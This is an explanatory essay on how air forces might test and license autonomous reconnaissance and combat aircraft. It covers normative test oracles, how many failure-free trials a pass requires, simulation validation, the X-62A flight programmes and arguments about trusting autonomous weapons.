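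Part of this doesn't carry over to machines, because teenagers get older and more experienced during those 18 months, and licensing authorities count on it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) observed that human licensing deals with maturity of judgement indirectly, through a minimum age, supervised instruction and a brief look at how the person behaves, and that no test by itself does the same for a machine. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan considered whether graduated licensing made sense for self-driving cars. Their answer, as reported in the Cars.com article *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?*, was "no … and yes". The "no" was because such cars, unlike people, would not benefit from it. The case for "yes" is stronger if the purpose of the stages is to inform the assessors, who learn a great deal about the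 software from its calm flights even if it cannot learn and so does not improve.

This approach assumes that failures depend on conditions people can name. Scheidt and Piatko described a system that works 90 per cent of the time and fails the other 10 per cent with "no rhyme or reason". They thought assessors might reasonably judge it less dependable than one that performs consistently across a range of temperatures or wind speeds. Limiting the unpredictable system to certain missions and weather would not make it safe to license, because its failures are spread across all conditions.

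### An answer key, a grader and a score

When a US Navy commanding officer designates a pilot as fully qualified, the officer is trusting the pilot to make good decisions when things go wrong. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland dissertation, called this "largely a trust process". Tate and colleagues wanted to replace it with an explicit test, which they called a normative oracle. It has three parts: an independent standard of good behaviour (nicknamed the answer key), a way to compare observed behaviour with that standard (the grader) and a way to score the result (the score). The oracle for the claim about the new closed area might look like this.

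| Part | What the testers write down |
|---|---|
| Answer key: what must never happen | The aircraft enters the closed area, or lands with fuel for less than 45 minutes. If the area appears around the aircraft, it leaves by the shortest safe route. |
| Answer key: what must happen | The controller receives a new plan within 60 seconds. The aircraft photographs at least 80 per cent of the reachable sites. "Reachable" means that a planning program, given the full record of weather and radars after the flight, finds a safe route to them before the deadline. |
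| Grader | Radar on the test range measures the aircraft's position, and a technician measures the remaining fuel. An image analyst who has not seen the route decides whether each photograph is usable. |
| Score | Entering the area, landing short of fuel or sending the plan late fails the flight. Otherwise the score is the percentage of reachable sites photographed, and 80 passes. Testers log the wind, the terrain and the number of sites beside each score. |

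The testers don't need to know the best route in advance. Tate and colleagues pointed out that a good path through rough terrain may be hard to choose, but it is easy to see afterwards that getting stuck was a bad outcome. The claim requires only four-fifths of the sites because the planning program has hindsight that the aircraft lacked.

Testers also have to decide which rules allow no exceptions. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a framework by Myers and Saigol for self-driving cars in which some rules must hold every time and others limit how often an undesirable outcome may occur. Under the oracle above, an aircraft must never enter the closed area. If a freak gust can carry any aircraft across the line, the testers may have to set a small acceptable rate of crossings instead.

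This oracle would still give full marks to an aircraft that flew one metre outside the closed area on every mission, which any reconnaissance pilot would call bad flying. Tate and colleagues explain in the companion volume why such gaps are common. At the lowest level, engineers can easily state what a circuit's voltage should be, and at the highest, everyone agrees that the aircraft should land safely, but correct behaviour between those levels is hard to define. A driverless car, for example, can obey every traffic law and still hesitate too long at a junction and brake in a way that makes its passengers uncomfortable.

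Testers could add a safety margin to the answer key, but the right margin depends on the wind, the threat and what the pilot would have to give up for it. Tate and colleagues accepted that some oracles would always depend on expert observation, and that some might consist entirely of experts' opinions. The examiner's judgement is therefore still part of the oracle. This still improves on the check ride if several experts score the same recorded flight separately, because testers can then see how far the experts disagree.

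The grader has to stay independent of the aircraft. On the Boeing 787, developers took a check for misaligned packets of transponder data and built it into the routine that handled them. They set no new standard for that routine and did not monitor it in testing. As a result, Tate and colleagues reported, the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. If the invented aircraft carries its own route-checker, its testers will need a separate one on the ground.

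### From evidence to permission

Test-flight scores are only part of the evidence. Tate and colleagues also listed mathematical proofs about the design, comparisons of the system's behaviour with its developers' predictions, earlier certificates for related claims, and the system's history in similar conditions. They thought the developer's track record might count too.

The companion volume adds some less obvious kinds of evidence, such as whether repairs work. If engineers diagnose a fault, change the software and find that the fault is gone and nothing else is worse, they probably understand their system. If three successive fixes fail to remove the fault, or create new ones, they probably don't, and the authority should trust their other explanations less. Steady improvement over years of testing also counts for more than a pass in one set of trials at the end. The volume rates acceptable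 behaviour in circumstances the developers did not plan for as much stronger evidence than success in a planned mission.

For the closed-area claim, the case might begin with a proof that the route-planner never produces a route through an area marked on its map. This is strong evidence about the planner, but testers would need separate evidence that the aircraft marks a reported area in the correct place on its map and flies the route it has planned. Scheidt and Piatko make the related point that proving engineers have coded a planning method correctly does not establish that the method finds good routes.

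The argument joins these pieces, and much of it involves checking that each part of the aircraft delivers what the next part needs. Scheidt and Piatko sketched this kind of check for a lorry approaching a stop sign. The component that decides to stop needs the sign's position to within a certain error at a range of 50 metres, so the component that locates the sign must be at least that accurate at that range. The same check can reveal a gap, as in their example of a delivery drone with two licensed components. One determines the drone's position, and the other follows major roads and avoids fixed obstacles such as trees and wires. Each has passed its own tests, but neither licence establishes that the drone will avoid a moving car. The number of flights the case needs is a separate, statistical question.

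Tate and colleagues did not claim that this scheme was workable in 2016, writing that progress in testing was "insufficient to support fielding of autonomous systems that have learning capability". Requirements in ordinary language were seldom complete or precise enough to turn into oracles. Even in safety engineering, the most advanced branch of the field, they found little concrete guidance on combining component licences into a licence for the whole system, or on working out how much confidence mixed evidence justifies. Testers would also have to test their simulators and oracles, which can be wrong.

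Later work has developed the idea of limits more than that of an answer key. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) treats a certificate as a list of permitted pairs of use and context, which assessors revise as they learn more. The approach follows the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, first for limited uses under close supervision and only gradually for wider ones. Testing begins in the laboratory. Testers then put the system in real surroundings under tight control and seek out hard cases to find where it stops performing well. In the last stage, the system works under supervision with no limits except those on the certificate. Assessors can move back to an earlier stage at any time.

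One of their examples shows how the same machine can be acceptable in one context and not in another. A delivery drone must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection, and the danger is that it lands on a delivery robot. Forced landings are rare in a suburb, where the signal is strong, but more likely in a city, where concrete buildings block it. The designers can keep the drone out of the city or change its use so that it lands only on prescribed rooftops. They can estimate the danger before anyone builds the drone, using a mathematical model in which the chance of losing the connection varies with the context.

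Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledged that mathematical methods give no guidance on how to translate people's values and the risks they will accept into such a model, so someone still has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Licensing may also serve a purpose beyond producing evidence. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may do more than technical checklists to build trust in these systems. That may well be true of the public, but familiarity would be a poor reason for a commander to rely on an aircraft.

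### Wingmen taught like student pilots

The US Air Force is now working through a sequence of this kind with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that it wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. One layer of each jet's software keeps it flying safely, and another, the "mission autonomy", does the tactical work a pilot would otherwise do. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use the jets. At a February 2026 panel, transcribed in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), he said his unit treats the mission software "much like we would a student pilot". The software first has to stay in its airspace, fly and avoid other aircraft. The unit adds harder tasks as confidence grows.

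The Navy followed the same order with target drones flown by software from the company Shield AI. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* described a demonstration in August that validated basic behaviours. In a second demonstration, on 11 December, two drones directed by a simulated fighter defended patrol positions against simulated enemies.

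Like evidence-based licensure, this starts with what is easy, and for the same reason. A failure at a simple task does little harm, and testers then know to hold off on the next one. The two differ mainly in what ends each stage. Tate and colleagues would have the testers write the claim and the oracle first, and the stage would end when the argument was good enough for a licence. The officers on the panel described confidence that grows as operators repeatedly see the software do what they expected. None mentioned a score the software had to reach before moving on. The Air Force may have such scores and not discuss them in public. If it has none, its instructors are judging the software much as they judge students, and those judgements contain assumptions about people.

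Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the acquisition programme, told the panel that one of the jets had taken off under one company's mission software and switched to another's in flight. A licence for the jet would therefore have to name the software, and probably the version. Jensen hopes eventually to criticise a flight in the debriefing and have a corrected version ready the next morning, which would leave very little time to check what else had changed. Helfrich also said that the software had behaved in the air as it had in simulation, though his team was still learning how to allow for wind and wind shear. Tate and colleagues chose wind as the condition for their first restricted licence.

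The jets have since moved on to harder work. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reported that Jensen's unit flew them outside a normal test environment, in an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The Air Force's independent operational testers watched so they could collect data for fielding decisions much earlier than usual. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the jets had flown in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, by a retired brigadier general (Cantwell, 2026), reported the February panel's caution that flight tests alone do not make the jets ready. In December, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick,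 2026) reported that the Air Force still had problems to solve before it could field any of them, including how much information they would add to a pilot's workload.

### As good as which human?

Jensen's final standard is for the software to become as good as a "highly proficient fighter pilot". Many people would set a lower standard and license a machine once it does the job at least as well as a qualified person.

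The best-known argument for a human benchmark in war comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Since the late 2000s he has argued that a machine is worth using in battle if it behaves better than soldiers do, even if it isn't perfect. He thought this was possible because a machine feels no fear or anger and does not have to shoot first to save itself when it is unsure what it has seen. Some critics, such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, doubted that machines could tell civilians from fighters or weigh the harm an attack would do. Good enough results would answer that objection, but not the philosopher Peter Asaro's, which is that a person must make the decision to kill. Asaro's objection doesn't apply to the invented aircraft, which carries no weapons, but it would apply to an armed version, however well it performed.

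In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings (2019), a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued for certifying autonomous weapons instead of banning them. Campaigners for a ban want to keep such weapons under "meaningful human control", a phrase Cummings considered too vague to be useful. She also doubted that a person under extreme time pressure has much control. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

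She proposed certification at two levels. Commanders would certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Engineers and military buyers would certify that the weapon can identify and engage that target with "better than human odds". She said the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this test for buildings and bridges, which do not move. For moving or unexpected targets, she wanted proof that a weapon is significantly better than people in similar circumstances at identifying the target, responding to events and following the rules of engagement. She argued that if a weapon ever passed, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

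In 2019, Cummings did not think that any weapon relying on machine learning could pass the test, or that anyone knew how to run it. Image-recognition software of the time could identify an upright school bus but fail when the bus lay on its side, and engineers could not predict when such errors would occur. In separate work, she examined how licensing examinations for people could be adapted to autonomous systems. Even an eye test would need adapting. Overturned vehicles are common on battlefields, so a machine's version would have to include vehicles at odd angles.

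Her cases also show how hard it is to decide whose performance the machine has to beat. In 1994 someone on a US radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but the controller who was talking to the F-15s did not know. A machine in the pilots' place would have lacked the same information. It might have recognised the helicopters' shape, or it might have done what the pilots did. If the benchmark is the pilot, the test is about recognising helicopters, but if it is the whole team, the test also has to include the controller not being told about the permission.

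Pilots within a squadron also differ in skill. A check ride sets a minimum, and about half the pilots who pass it are worse than the typical pilot, yet the Air Force sends them on missions. Requiring a machine to match the average pilot therefore holds it to a higher standard than a person, and Jensen's "highly proficient" pilot is a higher standard still. There is a reasonable case for asking more of machines. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) noted that differences between human operators give some protection against the whole fleet failing in the same way. A weak pilot endangers one aircraft, but flawed shared software can cause coherent failure, in which many machines make the same error because they share a design and training.

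The Air Force would also have to measure its pilots' error rates first, because a check ride only produces grades, such as a Q in airmanship. Testers would need to have a good sample of pilots fly the same scenarios as the machine, with the same information, and score both with the same oracle.

They would then have to decide which errors count and by how much. The 2024 survey of safety monitoring describes one method for self-driving cars, in which De Gelder and colleagues estimate the expected number of injuries and compare it with road crash statistics. For the invented aircraft, the errors include a missed photograph, a lost aircraft and an accidental flight over a neutral country, which have no obvious common unit. A human pilot is also the wrong model for some decisions. A pilot rightly abandons a site that would put the crew in serious danger. With nobody on board, the Air Force might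 prefer to risk the aircraft for an important picture, but an oracle that copied the pilot's choice would mark the aircraft down for taking that risk.

A machine that is better on average can still be much worse in rare cases. Suppose that qualified pilots stray into forbidden airspace on one flight in 1,000, whether or not an enemy is jamming satellite navigation. An autonomous aircraft strays on only one flight in 10,000 in normal conditions, but on one in 25 when there is jamming. The enemy decides how many flights to jam. If it jams 1 per cent, then in 10,000 flights the pilots stray 10 times and the aircraft about five times, so the aircraft appears twice as good. If it jams 10 per cent, the pilots still stray 10 times, but the aircraft strays about 41 times. The aircraft does worse than the pilots once jamming affects a little over 2 per cent of flights.

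The authority could respond by comparing the aircraft with pilots separately in each condition, and licensing it only where it does at least as well. In this example, that means keeping it out of jammed airspace. But planners won't always know before takeoff where the jamming will be, so the aircraft would have to recognise it in flight and leave safely. The claim that it can do this would need its own oracle and evidence.

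## How many trials a pass requires

Suppose the invented aircraft flies five missions on which a controller reports a new closed area, and passes all five. An examiner would qualify a pilot on less evidence, but an aircraft that fails one such mission in five over the long run could easily have the same record. Its chance of passing each flight would be 0.8, so its chance of passing all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

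The general calculation makes two assumptions: every flight has the same chance of failure, p, and no flight affects the result of another. The chance of n clean flights is then (1 − p)^n. Testers conventionally look for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, because any worse aircraft would produce such a record less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

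p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Beyond about 30 flights, 3/n is a good enough approximation.

| Flights, all clean | Highest failure rate still open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An aircraft that has flown five missions without a failure may well be almost perfect, but its testers can't yet distinguish it from one that fails nearly half its missions. The same is true of Heron's program, which beat the F-16 pilot in all five of their fights in 2020.

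At one flight every weekday, 299 flights take nearly 14 months and 2,995 take eleven and a half years. If the testers allow one failure, they need 473 flights to show 99 per cent reliability. Even an aircraft that fails only one mission in 1,000, ten times better than that requirement, has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 flights. The testers have to settle the number of flights and the permitted failures before they begin. If they instead restarted the count after every failure, even a bad aircraft would eventually complete 299 successful flights in a row and pass.

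The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the research organisation RAND, in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving alone before putting them on sale, and would need other methods as well.

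### Why a pilot needs fewer

Pilots don't need 299 flights without a failure to qualify, partly because instructors have already watched them fly for months. The check ride is only the last small part of that record. The examiner also knows how other pilots have performed after qualifying.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of the candidates who reach the check ride are competent and get one task in 100 wrong, while the other 5 per cent are weak and get one in four wrong. A competent candidate has a 95 per cent chance of completing five tasks without error, and a weak one has a 24 per cent chance. So only about 1.3 per cent of the candidates who complete all five without error are weak. The examiner can sign the certificate with some confidence, mostly because training has already removed nearly all the weak candidates.

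The examiner of a new kind of machine has no such records. If the examiner thinks the machine is as likely to be bad as good before the test, the same five clean tasks leave a 20 per cent chance that it is bad. That figure also assumes that machines come in the same two kinds as pilots, but a machine might do every task on the test perfectly and be hopeless at something no examiner would think of testing in a person.

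A dependability case can make up for some of the missing background, but testers have to collect the evidence for it. A pilot's examiner starts with most of that background.

### Flights that resemble the missions

The formula applies only to missions like the ones in the trial. Suppose the aircraft completes 299 flights without a failure, nine of them in icing conditions, and its squadron then moves to northern Norway for the winter. The full trial demonstrated a failure rate of at most 1 per cent across its mix of conditions. But only the nine icing flights resemble the ones the aircraft will now make, and nine flights without a failure demonstrate a rate of at most 28 per cent.

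Testers could avoid this if they knew how often each situation would come up in service and flew the trials in the same proportions. According to Sparrow and colleagues, they probably won't know this for autonomous systems, even if no enemy is involved. Missions are likely to change once the system enters service. An air force that no longer risks losing a crew will send a reconnaissance aircraft to places where it never sent pilots, and it will have no record of how the weather, radars and radio conditions there affect a flight.

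An enemy also looks for the situations the machine handles worst and then causes them. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) gives the example of an illusion that makes an uncrewed aircraft sense a nearby object and repeatedly triggers its collision avoidance. A human pilot would probably recognize the trick after the second or third time. As with jamming, the enemy would decide how often this happened, however rare it had been in peacetime trials.

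The failure rate then depends on how much the enemy has learned, as well as on the aircraft. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends that testers try to measure how quickly an adversary can find a way to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can counter the exploit. These measurements are sensible, but an air force can't use them to calculate how many flights without a failure a pass requires.

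### State-space explosion

A machine's state is the combination of everything that could affect what it does next: its sensor readings, its memory, its mission and the actions it is considering. Suppose testers describe each of the invented aircraft's missions by ten features, such as wind, cloud, fuel and the position of the nearest radar, and allow each feature only five values. That gives nearly ten million combinations. A simulator that ran one mission a second would finish them in less than four months. With 20 features, which would still describe a flight only crudely, it would need about three million years. Engineers call this growth state-space explosion, and it rules out exhaustive testing.

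Engineers have never tested ordinary equipment at every possible setting. They measure an engine's fuel consumption at 200 and 300 knots and estimate it at 250, because consumption changes smoothly with speed. Statistical methods for designing experiments extend this idea to many variables at once. But the behavior of software that chooses between courses of action doesn't always change smoothly. In slightly more wind, an autonomous aircraft may fly south of a mountain instead of north and meet entirely different hazards. Good results at 15 and 20 knots of wind would not show that it does well at 17. Sparrow and colleagues therefore argued that neither the established statistical methods nor exhaustive testing could guarantee adequate coverage of such a system's states.

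They also wrote that the number of combinations makes even a representative sample impossible. This seems too strong if it refers to the number alone. Pollsters can question 1,000 people and estimate opinion in a small country or a very large one with about the same accuracy. Likewise, if testers could draw 299 missions at random from all those the aircraft will ever fly, the 1 per cent bound would hold whether there were a thousand possible situations or a trillion. But nobody has a list of future missions to draw from, which is a more serious difficulty. A random sample is also a poor way to find a rare disaster, because most of the flights in it would be ordinary.

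Armed forces field some equipment whose failure rates are too low to verify by trials alone. Sparrow and colleagues mention explosives, for which analysts typically have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million. By the formula, that would take 3 million or 30 million trials without a failure. Analysts don't need that many because they argue from all the available information, including how such materials behave.

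A Doppler radar, which detects objects by their motion, shows how much such knowledge helps a tester. Theory predicts that the radar will detect fast vehicles easily, confuse slow ones with foliage moving in the wind, and perhaps not distinguish some parked vehicles from their background at all. Its testers therefore know where to concentrate their trials and which failures the engineers can fix. Nobody has a comparable theory of which problems are easy and which are hard for a machine that plans its own missions. This is why Sparrow and colleagues wanted instruments that show testers how the machine reached each decision, so that confidence need not depend on mission results alone.

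### Twenty copies of the same pilot

All these calculations concern one aircraft at a time. Suppose that an air force sends out 20, each of which errs on 1 per cent of its missions.

If the errors are independent, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 aircraft errs. The chance that all 20 err is 0.01 to the 20th power, or one in 10^40, so in practice it never happens. If the aircraft are identical copies in the same situation, they all make the same decision, so all 20 err on one mission in 100 and none errs on the other 99.

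Independent errors and coherent failure both average 0.2 errors per mission, so a tester who records only the average will not notice any difference. The difference matters to a commander whose operation needs usable pictures from at least 15 of the 20 aircraft. That operation would fail about once in 30 million attempts with independent errors, and once in 100 with coherent failure.

Real fleets lie somewhere in between. Twenty aircraft over 20 towns encounter different weather and radars, so a fault that depends on local conditions will affect only some of them. A mistake in the shared map, or a jamming signal that covers the whole region, could affect them all. Pilots don't err quite independently either, since they learn from the same manuals and hear the same briefing. But a pilot puzzled by an instruction may well ask about it on the radio before the others have acted on it.

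Because the aircraft share software, testers who fly 20 copies through the same scenario on the same afternoon learn little more than they would from flying one. The extra aircraft shorten the trial only if each meets a different situation. An air force could reduce the risk of coherent failure by buying route-planning software from two developers and dividing the fleet between the two versions, but it would then have to qualify each version with 299 flights.

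### What simulation and a search for failures add

A simulator removes most of the limits on the number of trials. Engineers can run 299 missions overnight, crash the aircraft as often as they like and test it in weather too dangerous for a real flight. But the results are for the simulated aircraft, and somebody has to establish how far they apply to the real one.

To validate a simulator, engineers fly the real aircraft through a range of conditions and record the flights. They then give the simulator the same wind, fuel and commands and check that its results match the recorded ones within tolerances set in advance. They should tune the simulator on only some of the flights and test it on the rest, because a simulator adjusted to reproduce particular flights will match those flights even if it is inaccurate for others.

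Validating a simulator also relies on a limited number of flights. If the simulated and real aircraft get the same result on all 30 flights held back for validation, the simulator could still be wrong about up to 9.5 per cent of missions. A million clean simulated missions would not by themselves bring the bound on the real failure rate below that. In practice engineers can do better, because they compare whole flight paths as well as results and can use the physics of flight to estimate what happens between the conditions they have checked. Physics helps much less with an unfamiliar radar or an enemy's tactics.

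The simulator doesn't have to be realistic in every respect. Sparrow and colleagues noted that a crude model of the weather may be enough to test decisions, as long as the machine receives sensor data in exactly the form it requires. Simpler models also run faster, which is useful when looking for failures.

Suppose the aircraft goes wrong in one situation out of every 10,000. A thousand simulated missions chosen at random have a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. A search is more likely to find it if it starts from a guess about where faults occur. Sparrow and colleagues describe work at Johns Hopkins APL on a tool called RAPT, which concentrates on places where a small change in the conditions produces a large change in the result. For the invented aircraft, the search might begin with scattered missions and find that the aircraft photographs every site in a 16-knot wind but turns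 for home in a 19-knot wind. It would then run many more missions at wind speeds between those two, varying the fuel and the radar's position as well, because the planner is more likely to make a bad decision near the point where its choice changes.

Testers can't estimate a failure rate from such a search. If it produces 40 failures in 10,000 runs, the rate in service could be far higher or far lower than 0.4 per cent, because the runs were chosen to provoke failures. The results do give engineers faults to repair and the licensing authority some conditions to exclude. A long search that finds no failures is encouraging, but how much depends on the quality of the search, and nobody can yet say which conditions are likely to trigger behaviour that the designers never imagined.

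Live flights supply real situations that no tester invented, which neither method can do. Porter and colleagues proposed a way to collect many more of them from systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They compared it to the training of hospital doctors. The authority first fields only the least risky ability, under supervision. While the machine does that job, its software also works out what it would have done if allowed to use its riskier abilities, and the testers record the results. For example, an aircraft licensed only for fixed routes could plan its own route on every mission without flying it. Each flight would give testers a trial drawn from the squadron's real missions. But they would see only the aircraft's first choice in each situation, not how it would have handled the consequences.

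### The X-62A flights

The U.S. Air Force has combined simulation and staged live flight in its work with the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose flight controls can imitate those of other aircraft. After the AlphaDogfight contest, developers flew their programs in the jet over several days in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

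The programs learned by fighting billions of simulated engagements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that they consistently beat human pilots in the simulator, which had no rule against overloading the airframe. The teams added the structural limits before the live flights. Without those limits, no number of simulated wins would have shown whether the programs could win without overloading a real aircraft.

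Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that the programme made 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The magazine counted 21 flights before the dogfights began, so the total may be higher. Safety pilots on board could disengage the software at any time, but they never had to take over, before or during the dogfights. The teams built up from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones, then to head-on passes against a crewed F-16, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The programme claimed that the software broke none of the training rules for human fighter pilots. Its manager would not say who won the dogfights, because the results are classified.

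Those 21 flights did not all test the same program. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reported that engineers reprogrammed the software almost daily, so any one version may have flown only once or twice. Even if all 21 had tested one version, the formula would leave open a chance of up to 13 per cent that a safety pilot would have to step in on the next flight. Frequent reprogramming was a good way to develop the software quickly, and the flights showed that a team could keep such tests safe with pilots aboard, but they provide little evidence of how reliable the last version was. Colonel James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, acknowledged at the time that neither civil nor military aviation had a way to certify programs of this kind for flight-critical systems.

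The task also left out part of a pilot's job. An engineer quoted in Eddins's *The United States Air Force's Focus on AI Research and Development* said the software always had the other aircraft's location. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the X-62A did not yet deal with real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air-to-air.

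In 2025 students at the school used the jet to test whether software trained in simulation would behave the same way in the air. In the project, called Have Remy, the software had to dodge simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin produced dozens of programs, and the best advanced through increasingly realistic simulators. Aerospace America reported that at least five reached the final stage of about six live flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* counted more than 100 test points in the air and said that engineers could develop and test updates within hours. Updates that fast would also make the earlier trials out of date within hours.

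The participants cared more about whether the real flights matched the simulated ones than about how many missiles the programs dodged, since some were impossible to avoid. They judged that the method had worked. Once, though, a program that wanted to turn left rolled the jet to the right and pushed its nose down, which left the crew floating in their seats. An examiner would probably not accept that from a pilot, but it might be reasonable in an aircraft without a crew, so the testers would need an answer key that specified whether the maneuver was acceptable.

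The jet now has a real sensor, an infrared pod. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced that the software had used the pod's data in 27 intercepts of a live T-38 over eight flights. The company described the intercepts as successful and mentioned no failed attempts. If there were none, and each intercept was an independent trial, the results would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 10.5 per cent. But intercepts on the same flight share weather, crew and software, and if each flight counts as one trial, that upper limit rises to 31 per cent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reported that the Air Force plans to add a radar next, which will again change what it is testing.

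Another set of X-62A flights tested a way to reduce the number of trials needed. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that monitors whoever is flying. It continually predicts whether a prepared backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, would still keep the jet within its limits. When the jet is well within those limits, the software leaves the pilot's commands unchanged. As the jet approaches a limit, the software blends in more of the backup manoeuvre, until the manoeuvre completely replaces the pilot's commands. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on altitude, acceleration and permitted airspace, and the software prevented it every time.

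Fourteen trials without a failure would not, alone, rule out a failure rate of up to 19 per cent, but here the evidence includes a mathematical proof that the method keeps an aircraft within its limits if the model of its motion is accurate. Such a supervisor could keep the invented aircraft out of a closed area however badly its route-planner performed, so testers would need far fewer flights to support that part of the claim. They would still need flights to show that the aircraft photographs enough sites. Singletary and colleagues designed the supervisor for both AI and human pilots, but in these flights it supervised only a human.

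By July 2026 the Air Force was also flying AI in ordinary F-16s modified for the purpose, with a pilot aboard who could switch it off. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general running DARPA's part of the work, said in DARPA (2026) that many hard questions remained about how well such software would perform in the confusion of war and how far anyone could trust it.

### People aren't tested exhaustively either

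The Air Force qualifies a pilot after a short examination and a flight, even though a pilot's brain has many more possible states than a route-planner does. It therefore seems unfair to require more testing for a machine.

The comparison rules out exhaustive testing as a standard, and Sparrow and colleagues don't ask for it. But it doesn't show that a short test is enough, because the first machine of its kind has no record of similar candidates to draw on. After several thousand missions in service, an air force would have such a record. It would know how often earlier versions had failed and how much a typical update had changed them, so it could reasonably accept a new version on fewer trials.

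Machines also have some advantages as candidates. A pilot's check ride qualifies one person, but 299 flights by one version of the software are evidence about every copy of it. A fleet of 150 aircraft could complete those flights in about two each. Testers can also run the software through the same emergency 100 times, changing one detail at a time, with no memory carried over between attempts. This isn't possible with a pilot, who would expect the emergency on the second attempt.

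## What is lost without an operator's values, beliefs and expectations

A clean trial record is evidence only about missions like those in the trial. Commanders still send pilots into situations that no trial included, and this usually works because they know something about a pilot's reasons for acting as well as the pilot's past performance. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argued that soldiers will need the same kind of knowledge about autonomous weapons, and that armed forces currently give them no way to acquire it.

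### Knowing what and knowing why

*What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British training card for developers of military AI, defines trust as accepting vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's "intentions or behaviour". This definition covers two different kinds of reliance. Thin trust is based on knowing what someone or something will do in familiar conditions, while thick trust is based on knowing why someone acts, which supports expectations in new conditions.

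A driver has thin trust in a lorry that has started every morning for a year. A platoon commander who sends a sergeant to deal with an angry crowd has thick trust in him. She may not know what he will say, but she knows that he will try to calm people down and won't fire unless he has to. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) notes, commenting on Roff and Danks, that this kind of understanding goes along with predictability but is importantly different from it.

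The argument has five steps:

1. Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment. A lorry has to start and a rifle has to fire, and the only "why" behind either is mechanical.
2. Soldiers need thick trust in one another, because conditions in battle change quickly and training cannot include them all.
3. A weapon that deserves to be called autonomous will not be predictable enough in war for thin trust.
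4. Its users therefore have to understand its values, its beliefs and its dispositions, meaning its tendencies to act in certain ways.
5. The way armed forces now buy, train with and deploy such weapons prevents users from gaining that understanding.

The argument depends on which weapons count as autonomous. In their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks included only machines that can find and attack targets on their own, recognise and respond to a change of context, and make plans that go beyond the immediate goal. They expected such machines in the near future. A missile that homes in on a radar doesn't qualify. The invented reconnaissance aircraft is unarmed, but it meets the conditions about context and planning, which make it hard to predict.

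This can be a problem even if the software doesn't learn in service. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks, a professor of philosophy and psychology, said that if he tells a robot to clear a room of hostile forces, he doesn't know how it will move through the room or what it will treat as hostile. He defined the systems that concern him by what the person deploying them can predict, given what that person knows. An engineer with access to the software might predict much more, so part of the problem may be that the person deploying the system lacks information that someone else already has.

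Roff and Danks called it a paradox that more autonomy leads to less trust. The ability to adapt to unfamiliar conditions makes a machine useful, but it also removes the basis on which soldiers trust equipment.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because the owners of an unpredictable weapon could restrict it, supervise it closely or not use it, instead of trying to understand it. Danks pointed out in the interview that Western armed forces have a strong reason to avoid systems they don't trust, since they hold the person who deployed the weapon responsible when it goes wrong. The conclusion is therefore that an armed force needs to understand the reasons behind a machine's behaviour if it wants to use the machine in changing conditions without someone directing it.

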